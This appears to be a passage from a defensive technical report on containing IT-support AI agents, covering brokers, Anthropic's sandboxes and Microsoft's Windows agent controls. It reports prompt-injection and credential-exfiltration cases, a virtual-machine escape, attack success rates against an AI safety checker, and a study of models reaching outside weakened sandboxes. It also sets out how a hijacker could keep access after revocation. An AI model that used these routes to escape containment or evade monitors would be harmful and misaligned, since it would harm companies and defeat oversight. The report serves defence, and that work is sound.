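Some faults will need an operation that isn't on the list. Microsoft acknowledges that staff with too few tools can't finish their work, and recommends testing the list over time and changing it as needed. The simplest answer is to give the ticket to a technician, along with the agent's diagnosis. This takes more time, but it doesn't increase what a hijacked agent can do.

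Temporary elevation is a faster option. A person approves extra rights for the agent, and they expire after a set time. For especially powerful roles, MITRE's *Privileged Account Management* suggests requiring at least two approvals.

The scope of a person's approval matters more than its duration. Suppose a laptop has a damaged sound setting that no listed operation can repair. A technician could give the agent permission for 15 minutes to restore only that setting on that laptop. If a hijacker controls the agent, the worst result is a laptop with the wrong sound setting. But if the technician approves a full administrator shell for 15 minutes, a hijacker could install a program that keeps working after the rights expire, because expiry doesn't undo changes the agent has already made.

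The broker should also track the session's time limit, close the session when it expires, and show the technician the exact operation, not only the agent's summary of it. If a repair needs a full shell, a technician should do it. If the agent does it instead, the company should treat the laptop as compromised afterward and reinstall its operating system.

If an unusual fault keeps recurring, the technician can turn the approved repair into a new operation with its own inputs, checks and cap. Each new operation reduces the number of approvals needed later but adds combinations of operations that someone has to review, so the company should remove operations the agent no longer uses.

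## Anthropic's Claude products: sandboxes and virtual machines around an agent

A broker controls the changes an agent can request, but the agent might still read passwords stored on the computer it runs on or send files to an outside address. A sandbox reduces those risks by limiting the files, programs and networks that the agent's code can reach. Anthropic's engineering account of May 2026 describes three ways of containing an agent. Anthropic is writing about its own products, none of which is an IT-support agent with administrator rights. The most useful parts of the account are its reports of several of the company's own failures.

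Anthropic writes that by May 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. By then, the company was putting most of its security effort into limiting what agents can reach.

### Users approve almost everything

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on a developer's computer. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each.

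Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

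The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the result, but a technician approving changes to a stranger's laptop is in much the same position. Claude Code's users were more critical of whole plans and rejected 39% of them, although some rejections were probably about quality rather than danger. A help desk could ask its technicians to approve one plan per repair instead of every command. A broker would then have to hold the agent to the approved plan, because a hijacker could submit a harmless plan and then do something else.

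Anthropic's own solution is auto mode, in which a second model checks each action before it runs. In the experiment, this model blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of those it missed, so 110 would have got past both. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome of this comparison because it was making auto mode the default for most of its customers.

Attackers can also write actions to get past the check. When the safety company Apollo Research did so, the model missed 12% of the attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Auto mode therefore does not provide the deterministic enforcement that Christodorescu and colleagues want. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is reasonable advice for a careful reviewer, but the experiment suggests that few reviewers stay careful.

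### A temporary container on Anthropic's servers

In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. A container is an isolated environment that usually shares the kernel of the computer it runs on. Anthropic uses gVisor, which handles the code's requests in a separate program so that they don't go straight to the real kernel. The container's files last for one session.

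A hijacked agent can read and change the files in that session and misuse any connectors, which are links to outside services that the user has authorised. The code has no access to the user's own computer, so for IT support this is the safest of the three designs but also the least useful. The agent could explain an error message that an employee pasted in, but it could not inspect or repair the laptop.

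### An operating-system sandbox on the user's computer

Claude Code needs access to a developer's files and programs, so Anthropic built its sandbox from operating system features (Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux). By default, a sandboxed command can read files, but it can write only inside the project folder and cannot use the network. The operating system applies these limits to the command and every program it starts.

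Claude asks for permission less often because it can work freely within the limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84% fewer requests in the company's internal use. This figure doesn't measure prevented harm, but fewer interruptions may help people pay attention. If a session that used to produce 100 requests now produces 16, the user never reaches the point where testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands. Even at the early refusal rate of 17%, though, a user would approve about five in six dangerous commands.

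A hijacked agent in this sandbox can change or delete anything in the project folder. It can also add harmful code that a colleague later runs outside the sandbox. Unless the company also restricts reading, the agent can look through files elsewhere on the computer and send them out through any network destination that someone has approved.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in sandbox covers only the commands Claude runs. Its file-editing tools, local connections to other software and hooks (scripts that start automatically at certain moments) run directly on the computer, unless the user runs all of Claude Code inside a stronger boundary. The sandbox also doesn't support Windows directly, so a company could not use it as it stands on the Windows laptops in the earlier examples.

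Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers sent Anthropic three reports of attacks that worked before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted a folder. In the simplest case, an attacker put a settings file into a shared project, and Claude Code ran the attacker's code as it started up. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user has agreed to trust the folder. An IT-support agent needs the same safeguard when it opens a faulty laptop's files, because an intruder may have caused the fault and left settings there for the agent to load.

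### A virtual machine with only chosen folders attached

Anthropic designed Claude Cowork for office workers and doesn't expect them to judge whether a command is safe. The first version ran the agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own Linux kernel, files and programs. The user attached a work folder to the virtual machine, and Cowork also attached Claude's settings folder. Login credentials stayed in the computer's own password store.

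A hijacked agent could damage anything in the attached folders and use any services the user had connected. Cowork can attach a folder as read-only, as fully writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The last option would still let a hijacker overwrite files, and overwriting was more common than deletion in the incidents Zhong and colleagues studied.

Anthropic lists six mechanisms that isolate the virtual machine. The Linux kernel inside it enforces four of them. An agent that gains root there controls that kernel and could switch them off. The other two are enforced outside that kernel and would stay in place. Anthropic's comparison of the three designs attributes the outer protection to the hypervisor and to vsock, a communication channel between the virtual machine and the host computer it runs on. Root inside the virtual machine gives the agent no rights over the hypervisor,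 just as administrator rights on Windows give no control over the isolated Secure Kernel.

However, in July 2026, Accomplish AI showed that an agent with root inside Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac could read and write files far outside the attached folder, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. The virtual machine was connected to the whole disk, and only a restriction inside it kept ordinary accounts away from the rest. An agent with root could therefore bypass the limit to chosen folders, which is the protection users would notice most. Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, and Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed.

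A company that relies on a virtual machine can test for this kind of mistake by having staff gain root access inside the machine and try to open a file that the agent should never see.

Anthropic had by then changed the design for a different reason. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent inside it could not respond, even to help with the fault. Anthropic moved the agent's main software onto the host, so that only the code Claude writes ran in the virtual machine. An IT-support agent has even more reason not to depend on a virtual machine on the computer it is repairing. The drawback is that Claude's own file tools then ran on the host too, and only permission checks in the application kept them to the attached folders.

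### An employee passes on the attack

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested what would happen if an attacker fooled an employee instead of the model. The researcher emailed a colleague to ask for help with a task and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like ordinary work instructions, but one step told Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

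The instruction came from the user, so Claude had no outside text to distrust. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. Checking the requester's identity would not have helped, because the requester was a real employee. On a help desk, the same trick would arrive in a genuine ticket from an employee.

Limits on files and network access would have worked because they apply no matter who gave the instruction or why. Claude could not have sent the credentials to the attacker's address without access to the credentials file, or with connections limited to approved destinations. Either limit would have been enough here, but Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both. An agent with no network limit can leak whatever it is allowed to read, and one with no file limit can tamper with files outside the sandbox to gain network access.

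After the exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the prompt in their internal chat to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. They added a distinctive marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Help desks could easily make the same mistake, because agents such as Amazon's VIGIL look up old cases, and a record of an attack may contain the text that caused it.

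### Data that left through an approved destination

A network limit is usually a list of approved destinations. Cowork's list included Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher reported that instructions in a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account on that service. The software checking the traffic let the files through because the address was approved.

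Anthropic concluded that approving a destination means approving every function it offers. It fixed this case by checking whose account a request uses, and Cowork now rejects requests made with anyone else's key. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell which requests come from Cowork. An agent that gained root in the virtual machine might be able to bypass the check.

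An IT-support agent needs to reach at least the ticket system, which can also carry data out. In Costello's test on ServiceNow, the agent leaked restricted text by copying it into a ticket that the attacker could read. If the company also lets the agent connect to a general file-sharing service to download drivers, a hijacked agent may be able to upload files there. It would be safer for a broker to fetch the approved driver, so that the agent needs no connection to the service.

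Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for Claude Code's cloud version. To save code to GitHub, a service where developers store their work, the agent sends a request to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks that the code is going to the permitted place and only then adds the real credential. The credential never enters the sandbox, so a hijacked agent can't steal it.

Network limits can also fail if someone misconfigures them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched its other tests, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports more misconfigured sandboxes, some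 of which models had made use of, though without compromising any outside system. A company should therefore try to reach a forbidden address from inside its own sandbox before relying on the limit, and again after every change to the network.

### What the host's security software could not see

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software could not monitor what Claude was doing. The boundary that confined the agent to its virtual machine also blocked the software from inspecting it, so the software detected only a single program with unreadable contents.

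Anthropic lets administrators export a log of events afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. The delay can add directly to the time to stop. If a company collected the log once an hour, an attack could run for up to an hour before anyone could notice it. In the earlier example, a hijacker with one live response account could ruin 150 more laptops in that hour, costing $75,000.

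Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* shows that the problem remains in the current version. Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, where a customer's endpoint software can't observe them. The move does improve the network limits, because all traffic from a session passes through a proxy that is outside the sandbox and that the agent can't reconfigure. Since 6 October 2026, individual subscribers can no longer choose to run new Cowork tasks on their own computers, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg mainly cited convenience in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*. He said the local virtual machine used a lot of disk space and battery, and work stopped when people closed their laptops.

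### NVIDIA's stricter limits

The chipmaker NVIDIA has a team that looks for weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them. Its advice for coding agents, in NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, resembles Anthropic's design but is stricter in places. NVIDIA treats three limits as mandatory:

- no network connections except to known, approved destinations
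- no writing to files outside the agent's working folder
- no writing to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are, even if the user approves

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the limits, as the Linux kernel does for Bubblewrap. A check inside the agent's software can examine a command before it starts but can't control what the command does next, so attackers use a permitted program to start a forbidden one. The kernel enforces its limits on both programs.

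Sandboxes such as Bubblewrap share the computer's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could give a hijacker control of the whole machine. NVIDIA therefore recommends a virtual machine where possible. It also recommends blocking the agent from reading files outside its folder; Claude Code's sandbox allows these reads by default. NVIDIA also says that software should never remember an approval, because after a user approves one change to a sensitive file, a hijacker could use the remembered approval to make a harmful change to the same file.

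Both companies' designs assume an agent with modest rights. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code won't start as root on Linux and macOS if the user has switched off permission requests. This rule excludes an IT-support agent that works as root, and nearly every repair such an agent makes would break NVIDIA's second rule.

### Repairing a computer from behind a boundary

None of Anthropic's three designs could have completed Atomicwork's printer ticket without extra access. Cowork's virtual machine, for instance, runs Linux, so it has no Windows print spooler. Anything the agent restarted inside it would not affect the laptop's spooler.

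A company could widen the sandbox's boundary by attaching the laptop's system folders and making them writable. The agent could then repair system files, but a hijacker could ruin the same files without escaping the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Most IT-support work needs access to the network or the host, which the same article names as a particular difficulty for sandboxing.

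An agent that can't finish a job inside its sandbox may also look for a way out, even if nobody has hijacked it. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes with something useful outside them. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that the tasks were ordinary system administration and that some were impossible to finish inside. Recent models looked or reached outside in 21–32% of the scenarios. In 0.6–1.6%, they went on to use what they found in a way that no reasonable reading allowed, compared with 12.7% and 25.8% for two earlier models.

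These rates don't measure how often agents escape in normal use, because the researchers made the sandboxes easy to leave and the scenarios tempting. The models also often suspected they were being tested, which may have made them behave better. Describing the sandbox and giving the model six rules cut escape attempts by 68–96%, but a hijacked agent would ignore such rules.

The alternative is for the agent to read and plan inside the boundary while a broker outside it makes the changes, using a fixed list of operations like the one described earlier. The table shows how the two would share a repair.

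| Part of the repair | Where it happens | What a hijacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket and help articles | Inside | Produce a false diagnosis |
| Study logs and settings | Inside, on copies from the laptop | Collect any secrets in the copies |
| Try out a change to a settings file | Inside, on a copy | Nothing to the real laptop |
| Restart a service, install a driver or change a setting | Outside, by the broker | Misuse listed operations, up to their caps |
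| Reply to the employee | Outside, through the ticket system | Send a misleading message, or leak secrets from the copies |

For the printer ticket, a small diagnostic program on the laptop would send the agent a list of stopped services. The agent would see that the print spooler was off and ask the broker to restart it. The diagnostic program should not copy passwords or tokens, because the agent can put anything it reads into a reply.

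The broker and the sandbox each cover a weakness in the other. A broker can't limit an agent that finds another route to the same powers, as the PocketOS agent did when it came across a stored token. An agent should find no such token in a sandbox that holds no credentials and can reach only the broker and the ticket system. But the sandbox can't distinguish a sensible repair from a harmful one, so the broker has to limit which of the agent's requests it allows.

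This division also restores some of the lost visibility. The company's security software still can't monitor the agent's thinking and planning, but it can monitor the laptop, where every change takes place, and the broker can raise an alarm during an attack.

Cowork's current version already works partly like this. The agent runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and when it needs a file from the user's computer, it has to request it from the Claude desktop app on that computer. The app checks each request against the user's permissions and opens only connected folders. But users can also let Claude operate their screen, mouse and keyboard through the same app. This removes much of the boundary's protection, because a hijacker could use that control to do almost anything the user can.

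All of this also requires the desktop app to be open, so a similar arrangement would not help after an outage like CrowdStrike's.

The broker is the part of this design most likely to fail. Anthropic found that the hypervisors, gVisor and other widely used components in its products held up, while software it had written itself caused its most serious failure. The Mac finding two months later only partly fits this pattern, because it relied on a flaw in the Linux kernel as well as on how Anthropic had connected the disk. A company's broker would be new software that few people had attacked, and it would control a possibly hijacked agent's access to administrator rights. It makes sense to keep the broker small, to have an established tool such as Just Enough Administration carry out the privileged step, and to pay outsiders to attack the broker before the agent handles its first ticket.

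## Windows, 2025–2026: separate agent accounts, execution containers and revocable permissions

Microsoft can build boundaries for agents into Windows itself, whereas Anthropic built its boundaries on top of other companies' operating systems. Between October 2025 and its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft announced separate accounts for agents, containers for the code they run and permissions that expire. Most of these features are for agents that help office workers and programmers, not agents that repair computers, and several are still previews.

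| Feature | What it does | Latest announced status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent account and workspace | Separates an agent from the person using the computer | Experimental preview, December 2025 |
| Process and session containers | Limit what an agent's code can reach on a computer | Generally available, October 2026 |
| Micro-VM containers | Do the same with stronger isolation | Experimental, October 2026 |
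| Intune policies for containers | Let a company set the limits centrally | Rolling out, November 2026 |
| Dynamic Permissions | Give an agent rights for one task at a time | Announced, October 2026 |
| Vulnerability Remediation Agent | Updates software across a company's computers | Limited public preview, November 2026 |

### A standard account and six folders

Microsoft started with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that uses a person's apps and files by clicking and typing. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent runs under its own standard account rather than the user's. This account lacks system-level privileges, so anyone who hijacks the agent should lack them too, even if the user is an administrator.

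The agent also gets a workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, where it can work while the employee uses the computer. It sees little of what the employee is doing. The feature is off by default. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the computer.

An agent in the workspace can request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Since an update to the preview in December 2025, the user can choose for each agent whether Windows always allows access, asks every time or never allows it. The choice covers all six folders, so a user who gives an agent access to sort photographs also gives it access to their documents. The agent can also use any folder that is open to every account on the computer, and any app installed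 for all users.

A hijacked agent with this access could read, overwrite or delete most of what a typical employee keeps on a laptop, but the laptop would still start. Microsoft promises to defend the workspace as a security boundary, a promise it doesn't make for User Account Control. The boundary doesn't protect files the user has chosen to share with the agent.

Microsoft also requires a trusted digital signature on agents that integrate with Windows, so that it can block any that turn out to be harmful. Blocking would help after a malicious update like the one to Amazon Q, but only once somebody had noticed it, because an update released through the vendor's normal process would probably carry a valid signature.

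### Microsoft Execution Containers

In June 2026, Microsoft released an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit for developers whose agents write and run code. The developer lists the files and network connections the code needs, and Windows blocks the rest. The agent can't change its own permissions, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*. MXC became generally available on 7 October.

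Developers can choose from four types of container, which IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* describes:

- A process container uses AppContainer, a Windows mechanism for restricting a single program. It responds quickly and suits short pieces of generated code.
- A session container gives the agent a separate Windows account and session, for long jobs or jobs that need a desktop.
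- A WSL container runs Linux tools on a Windows computer.
- A micro-VM is a small virtual machine, for the riskiest work. It is still experimental.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) attributes the company's interest in micro-VMs to research on language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes.

A container may cover only part of an agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* gives the example of a coding agent that runs in the user's own session, while its tool calls and the code it writes can run in containers. If planted text leads the model to write harmful code, the container can limit what that code can do. But a malicious update to the agent's main program would run with the user's rights and could bypass the container, just as it could bypass Progent's wrapper.

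MXC has three modes. Enforcement mode blocks anything the developer hasn't allowed. Learning mode also blocks it, but records each refused attempt so that the developer can see what the agent needed. Permissive mode records the attempts and lets them through, although other Windows protections still apply. A company that leaves permissive mode on after testing is running the agent without container limits. If someone hijacks the agent during a test, the log will include the attacker's requests, and a developer who allows everything in the log will also allow those.

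It's unclear how well the containers withstand an attack. In the code repository for the June preview, Microsoft warned developers not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary and said some of the policies the toolkit generated were too permissive. On Windows, the preview also couldn't yet block a listed folder or restrict network connections to particular addresses. Microsoft may have fixed all of this before general availability in October, but a company should confirm that in the documentation for the version it installs.

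The claims about MXC's protection come from Microsoft and from press coverage of its announcements, not from independent tests. Microsoft's June post quotes praise from OpenAI and Nous Research, but both were working with Microsoft on the product, and neither reports a test result. A useful test would run hostile code in a container and record every file and address it could reach. Outsiders exposed the flaw in Claude Cowork's virtual machine in a similar way.

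An IT-support agent also needs power over the computer outside its container, which these containers are meant to prevent. Microsoft says of Windows containers in general that a design has no robust security boundary if it lets a process with administrator rights interact with the host computer. This guidance is older than MXC, but the reasoning probably applies to it too. As with Anthropic's designs, a help desk would still need a broker outside the container to make repairs.

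### Who can change the container's limits

At first, only the developer could set an MXC container's limits. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft released MXC in October and left Intune policies for later. In November, Microsoft began rolling out policies that let a company restrict which files and network resources supported agents can use. According to Clubic, a company's restrictions on process containers apply regardless of what the developer allows. The policies don't cover agents that don't support MXC.

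The company's Intune administrators control these policies, so the policies are a reasonable limit on a desktop agent, which has no role in Intune. They may not limit an IT-support agent that manages computers through Intune. If that agent's role allows it to edit container policies, a hijacker can loosen the limits on every other agent in the company. The company should remove this right from the agent and check whether Multi Admin Approval covers changes to the policies.

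Intune has another new policy, in public preview, for agents that the company hasn't approved. The policy marks a Windows computer as noncompliant if the computer runs a listed program, and the company's sign-in rules can then block that computer from company resources. An attacker who could edit the list could add a program that every employee uses and lock out the whole company. Staff could reverse this quickly if they could still sign in.

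### An identity for each agent

Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own identity in the system that controls sign-ins across the company. Microsoft first previewed it in May 2025 and widened the preview that November, according to ITPro's *Microsoft opens up Entra Agent ID preview with new AI features*. A company can list its agents and apply access rules to them with the same tools it uses for employees. In October 2026, Microsoft announced it was extending these identities to agents that its security sensors detect on employees' computers, including agents nobody had registered.

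A separate identity makes an attack easier to investigate, because the logs distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's. They still don't show whose words led to an action, which was the information missing in the case of Costello's planted ticket. A separate identity also makes the agent easier to stop. If an agent uses an employee's account, disabling the account also stops the employee from working, so a security team may hesitate to do it on suspicion alone. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*, one of Microsoft's aims is to contain a risky agent without locking out its user.

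Companies also have to remove identities they no longer need. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* relays a warning from Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report that agents accumulate access that is "rarely revoked". Microsoft wants every agent to have a human responsible for it. Entra can transfer that responsibility when the person leaves the company, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026). Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* describes a tool, available only in public preview, that can automatically remove unneeded identities. An abandoned IT-support agent whose credentials still work is particularly dangerous because nobody is watching it or expects it to do anything.

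### One permission, from request to expiry

On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced Dynamic Permissions, which are meant to give an agent only the rights it needs for an approved task, and only until the task ends. According to Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*, the agent would start with no standing rights.

Suppose a technician asks an agent to correct the list of people who can open the sales team's shared folder. The technician can manage the sales folders but not the payroll folders. If Dynamic Permissions worked as Microsoft describes, the permission would go through these stages:

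1. The agent starts with its own identity and no access to any folder.
2. The technician assigns the task, which needs the right to change one folder's access list for, say, 30 minutes.
3. The system checks that the company's policies allow the change and that the technician could make it without the agent. A request for a payroll folder would fail at this point.
4. If the company treats the change as high-impact, a person has to approve it.
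5. The agent corrects the list.
6. The task ends and the permission expires. The technician's own access stays the same.

The system also monitors the agent for problems during the task. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray from the job* describes an expense-processing agent that encounters suspicious instructions and tries to do something unrelated. The system could revoke the agent's permission to approve expenses but still let it read them. If the risk increased further, the system could isolate or stop the agent.

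Microsoft wants deterministic controls around its agents, and removing a permission can be one, but deciding whether an agent is drifting from its task takes judgement. According to The Indian Express, Microsoft gives much of that supervision to other AI agents. They may miss an attack that looks like normal work, such as a request for an approved driver that the laptop doesn't need. If a false alarm stops an IT-support agent after it has removed an old driver but before it has installed the new one, the laptop may be left without a working driver. A broker should therefore finish or undo a change it has already started before it refuses further requests.

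According to Mondaq, Microsoft's Digital Defense Report calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk", because the system that needs reviewing often decides whether to ask for a review. The approval in stage 4 has this weakness, so company policy, not the agent, should determine which changes need approval.

### When the user is an administrator

Microsoft had already stated in its 2025 preview that an agent must not have more rights than the user who starts it, "including administrative rights". Combined with the other limits, the rule looks like this:

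agent's authority = rights the task needs ∩ rights the user has ∩ rights company policy allows

Limiting an agent to its user's rights prevents the simplest kind of confused deputy. An ordinary employee has few rights and can't use the agent to open payroll records that they couldn't open themselves. But when the user is an administrator with every right, this limit removes nothing, and only the task and the company's policy still restrict the agent.

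Costello's planted ticket was a case of this kind, because an administrator had started the conversation. Limiting the agent to its task might have stopped the attack, because categorising one ticket doesn't require opening another. But if the administrator had asked the agent to deal with all the day's tickets, reading the restricted one might have counted as part of the task.

A help-desk agent acting for an ordinary employee needs a broker to restart the print spooler, as it did under David C's rule. An agent acting for a technician with full administrator rights can make the repair itself, but the rule hardly restrains it, so the broker is safer. Technicians who direct agents could use an account with narrow rights and keep their administrator accounts for work they do by hand.

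The standard account in the 2025 preview is stricter than the rule because it gives the agent fewer rights than an administrator who starts it, whatever the task.

### How long it takes to stop an agent

The time to stop has three parts:

time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + time for the block to take effect

Revoking an agent's permissions depends on how the agent proves its authority. When an agent signs in, Entra issues an access token, a signed pass that the agent's software shows to other services. A service can often check the token's signature and expiry without contacting Entra again, so the token may keep working after someone disables the agent's identity.

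Help Net Security reports that after an administrator deactivates an application with Entra's App Deactivation feature, the application can't get new access tokens. Tokens it already has may keep working, so a cautious company would assume that they last until they expire.

The next table uses the earlier example of a hijacker who ruins 2.5 laptops a minute through live response, at a cost of $500 each. It assumes the security team takes ten minutes to notice and decide, a token lasts an hour, and cancelling a token or isolating a computer takes two minutes. These times are hypothetical, not Microsoft's figures.

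| Response | Time to stop, at worst | Laptops ruined | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the token to expire | Never, if the agent can renew it | Eventually all 10,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Disable the agent's identity | 70 minutes | 175 | $87,500 |
| Disable the identity and cancel the token | 12 minutes | 30 | $15,000 |
| Isolate the computer that runs the agent | 12 minutes | 30 | $15,000 |

Waiting for a token to expire is not enough to end the agent's access, because its software can request a new one first. A permission tied to a task would end with the task, but a hijacker might be able to start another task.

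Cancelling a token works only if the services that accept it check whether it is still valid. Isolating a computer, which means cutting its network connections, doesn't depend on those checks, but programs already running on the computer can go on deleting its files. If the agent runs on its vendor's servers, isolating an employee's laptop protects that laptop, but the agent can still damage other systems.

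Microsoft's October announcement lists several automatic responses, including revoking access, isolating the agent's environment and stopping it. Help Net Security's report gives no timings for these responses. A company can measure how long access lasts after an agent's identity is disabled by having a test agent send a harmless request every ten seconds, disabling its identity, and noting when the last request succeeds. It should repeat this for every service the agent uses, because one may refuse the token at once while another accepts it for the rest of the hour.

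Work already under way can continue even longer, because cancelling a live response command doesn't stop it on the device. In this example, though, the delay affects at most the five laptops the hijacker was acting on when the token stopped working.

Automatic detection could save most of the ten minutes that the security team needs. If the system noticed the attack within one minute and blocked the agent two minutes later, the hijacker would ruin seven or eight laptops through live response. An unlimited fleet command would still reach 3,000 laptops and cost $1.5 million. If the detector missed the attack, the company would have to rely on its staff, so the damage bound should use the team's ten minutes.

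A broker lets the company stop privileged actions faster. It checks each request as it arrives, so once staff tell it to refuse everything from the agent, the next request fails even if the agent's token has not expired. Its caps also limit the damage when staff respond slowly. With the earlier limit of ten driver installations an hour, a hijacker could ruin ten laptops in 12 minutes and 20 in 70 minutes.

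### Changes that survive revocation

Revoking an agent's authority prevents new actions under its identity. It doesn't undo earlier ones, and some of those can let the attacker continue.

| Change made before revocation | Why it still works | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| New user account | It has its own password and rights | Someone finds and disables it |
| Scheduled task or new service | Windows runs it under whatever account it names | Someone removes it, or reinstalls Windows |
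| Script assigned through Intune | The console goes on sending it to computers | Someone withdraws the assignment |
| Copied password or token | It belongs to a different identity | Someone changes or cancels it |
| Looser container policy | It applies to other agents as well | Someone restores the saved policy |

A hijacker who expects to lose access could schedule the damage in advance. For example, on Wednesday the agent could create a task on 500 laptops that will delete their users' files on Friday night. If the security team disables the agent on Wednesday afternoon, everything will appear normal, but the tasks will still run on Friday unless somebody finds and removes them. The time to stop in the damage-bound formula would then run until somebody removed the tasks, not until the agent lost its rights.

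On some company computers running the 2025 preview, Windows failed to remove the user profiles it had created for agent accounts when Copilot Actions closed. The fault was harmless, and Microsoft called it a known issue and said it was working on a fix. But it shows that ending an agent's session doesn't always clean up after it, so a company shouldn't assume that disabling an agent removes everything the agent created.

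A broker's log makes it much easier to find what a hijacked agent changed, because it lists every change the agent requested. If the agent had a full administrator shell, the company has no list it can trust, so reinstalling Windows is safer than trying to find every change.

### Why stopping the agent needs separate credentials

An agent must have no control over the accounts that can stop it. A hijacked agent that can reset passwords could first lock out the security team's on-call member. If the team needs an extra hour to regain access, the hijacker in the earlier example can ruin 150 more laptops, costing $75,000.

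A company could keep two emergency accounts that only a physical security key can unlock, and store the keys in a safe. The agent should have no rights over these accounts or the policies that govern them. Staff should practise using the accounts, ideally in the same exercise that measures how long the agent's token lasts.

The same separation should apply to restarting the agent. Entra keeps a deactivated application's settings and permissions so that an administrator can reactivate it later. This is useful for an investigation, but a hijacker who controls an account that can reactivate the agent can restore all the agent's rights at once.

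In a post quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*, Nadim Abdo, who is responsible for identity products at Microsoft, writes that the controls on a model must be somewhere "the model cannot bypass or tamper with them". Microsoft's supervising agents also need controls they cannot bypass. They can isolate or stop other agents, so a hijacker who took one over could switch off a company's automated support and defences together.

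### An agent that patches the whole fleet

The Vulnerability Remediation Agent is closer to an IT-support agent than Copilot Actions is, because it changes the software on a company's computers. According to Microsoft, it combines Defender's information about security flaws with Intune's information about devices and apps, then plans and carries out fixes for the most urgent flaws. These fixes can include automatic updates to applications and the operating system. An administrator can start the agent from Intune at any time, and it can also run as part of Project Perception, Microsoft's group of AI security agents.

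| | Desktop agent in a session container | Vulnerability Remediation Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | One computer | Computers managed through Intune |
| Identity | A separate local account, or one in Entra | Not stated in Microsoft's Ignite description |
| Main limit | The files and network connections the container allows | Permissions not stated in that description |
| Human approval | Depends on the app and the company's policy | Steps not stated in that description |
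| Worst plausible result | Loss or theft of the files it can reach | A harmful update on every computer it can reach |

The missing details determine how much damage a hijack could do. If the agent uses the rights of the administrator who starts it, the rule about not exceeding the user's authority may allow it to update every computer in the company. If it has its own identity, its limits depend on the role assigned to that identity. Help Net Security reports that people keep control of "consequential decisions" in Project Perception, but that could mean approving each plan, each update or only the general objective. A company should get answers to these questions before it turns the agent on, and test them by requesting an update that ought to need approval.

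The container protections probably don't limit what the remediation agent can install. Microsoft's description of the agent doesn't mention a container, and MXC restricts programs on the computer where they run. The agent works through Intune, which delivers the updates to other computers, so the updates would install outside the container even if the agent did its planning in one.

An attacker might plant text in the information the agent studies. If that information includes the names of installed programs, an attacker who controls one laptop could install a program with a misleading name. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, false records led agents to replace software with an older version that had known flaws. An attacker might also want the agent to do less, for instance to treat a dangerous flaw as already fixed. This wouldn't crash any computers, so the company might not notice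 until someone exploited the flaw.

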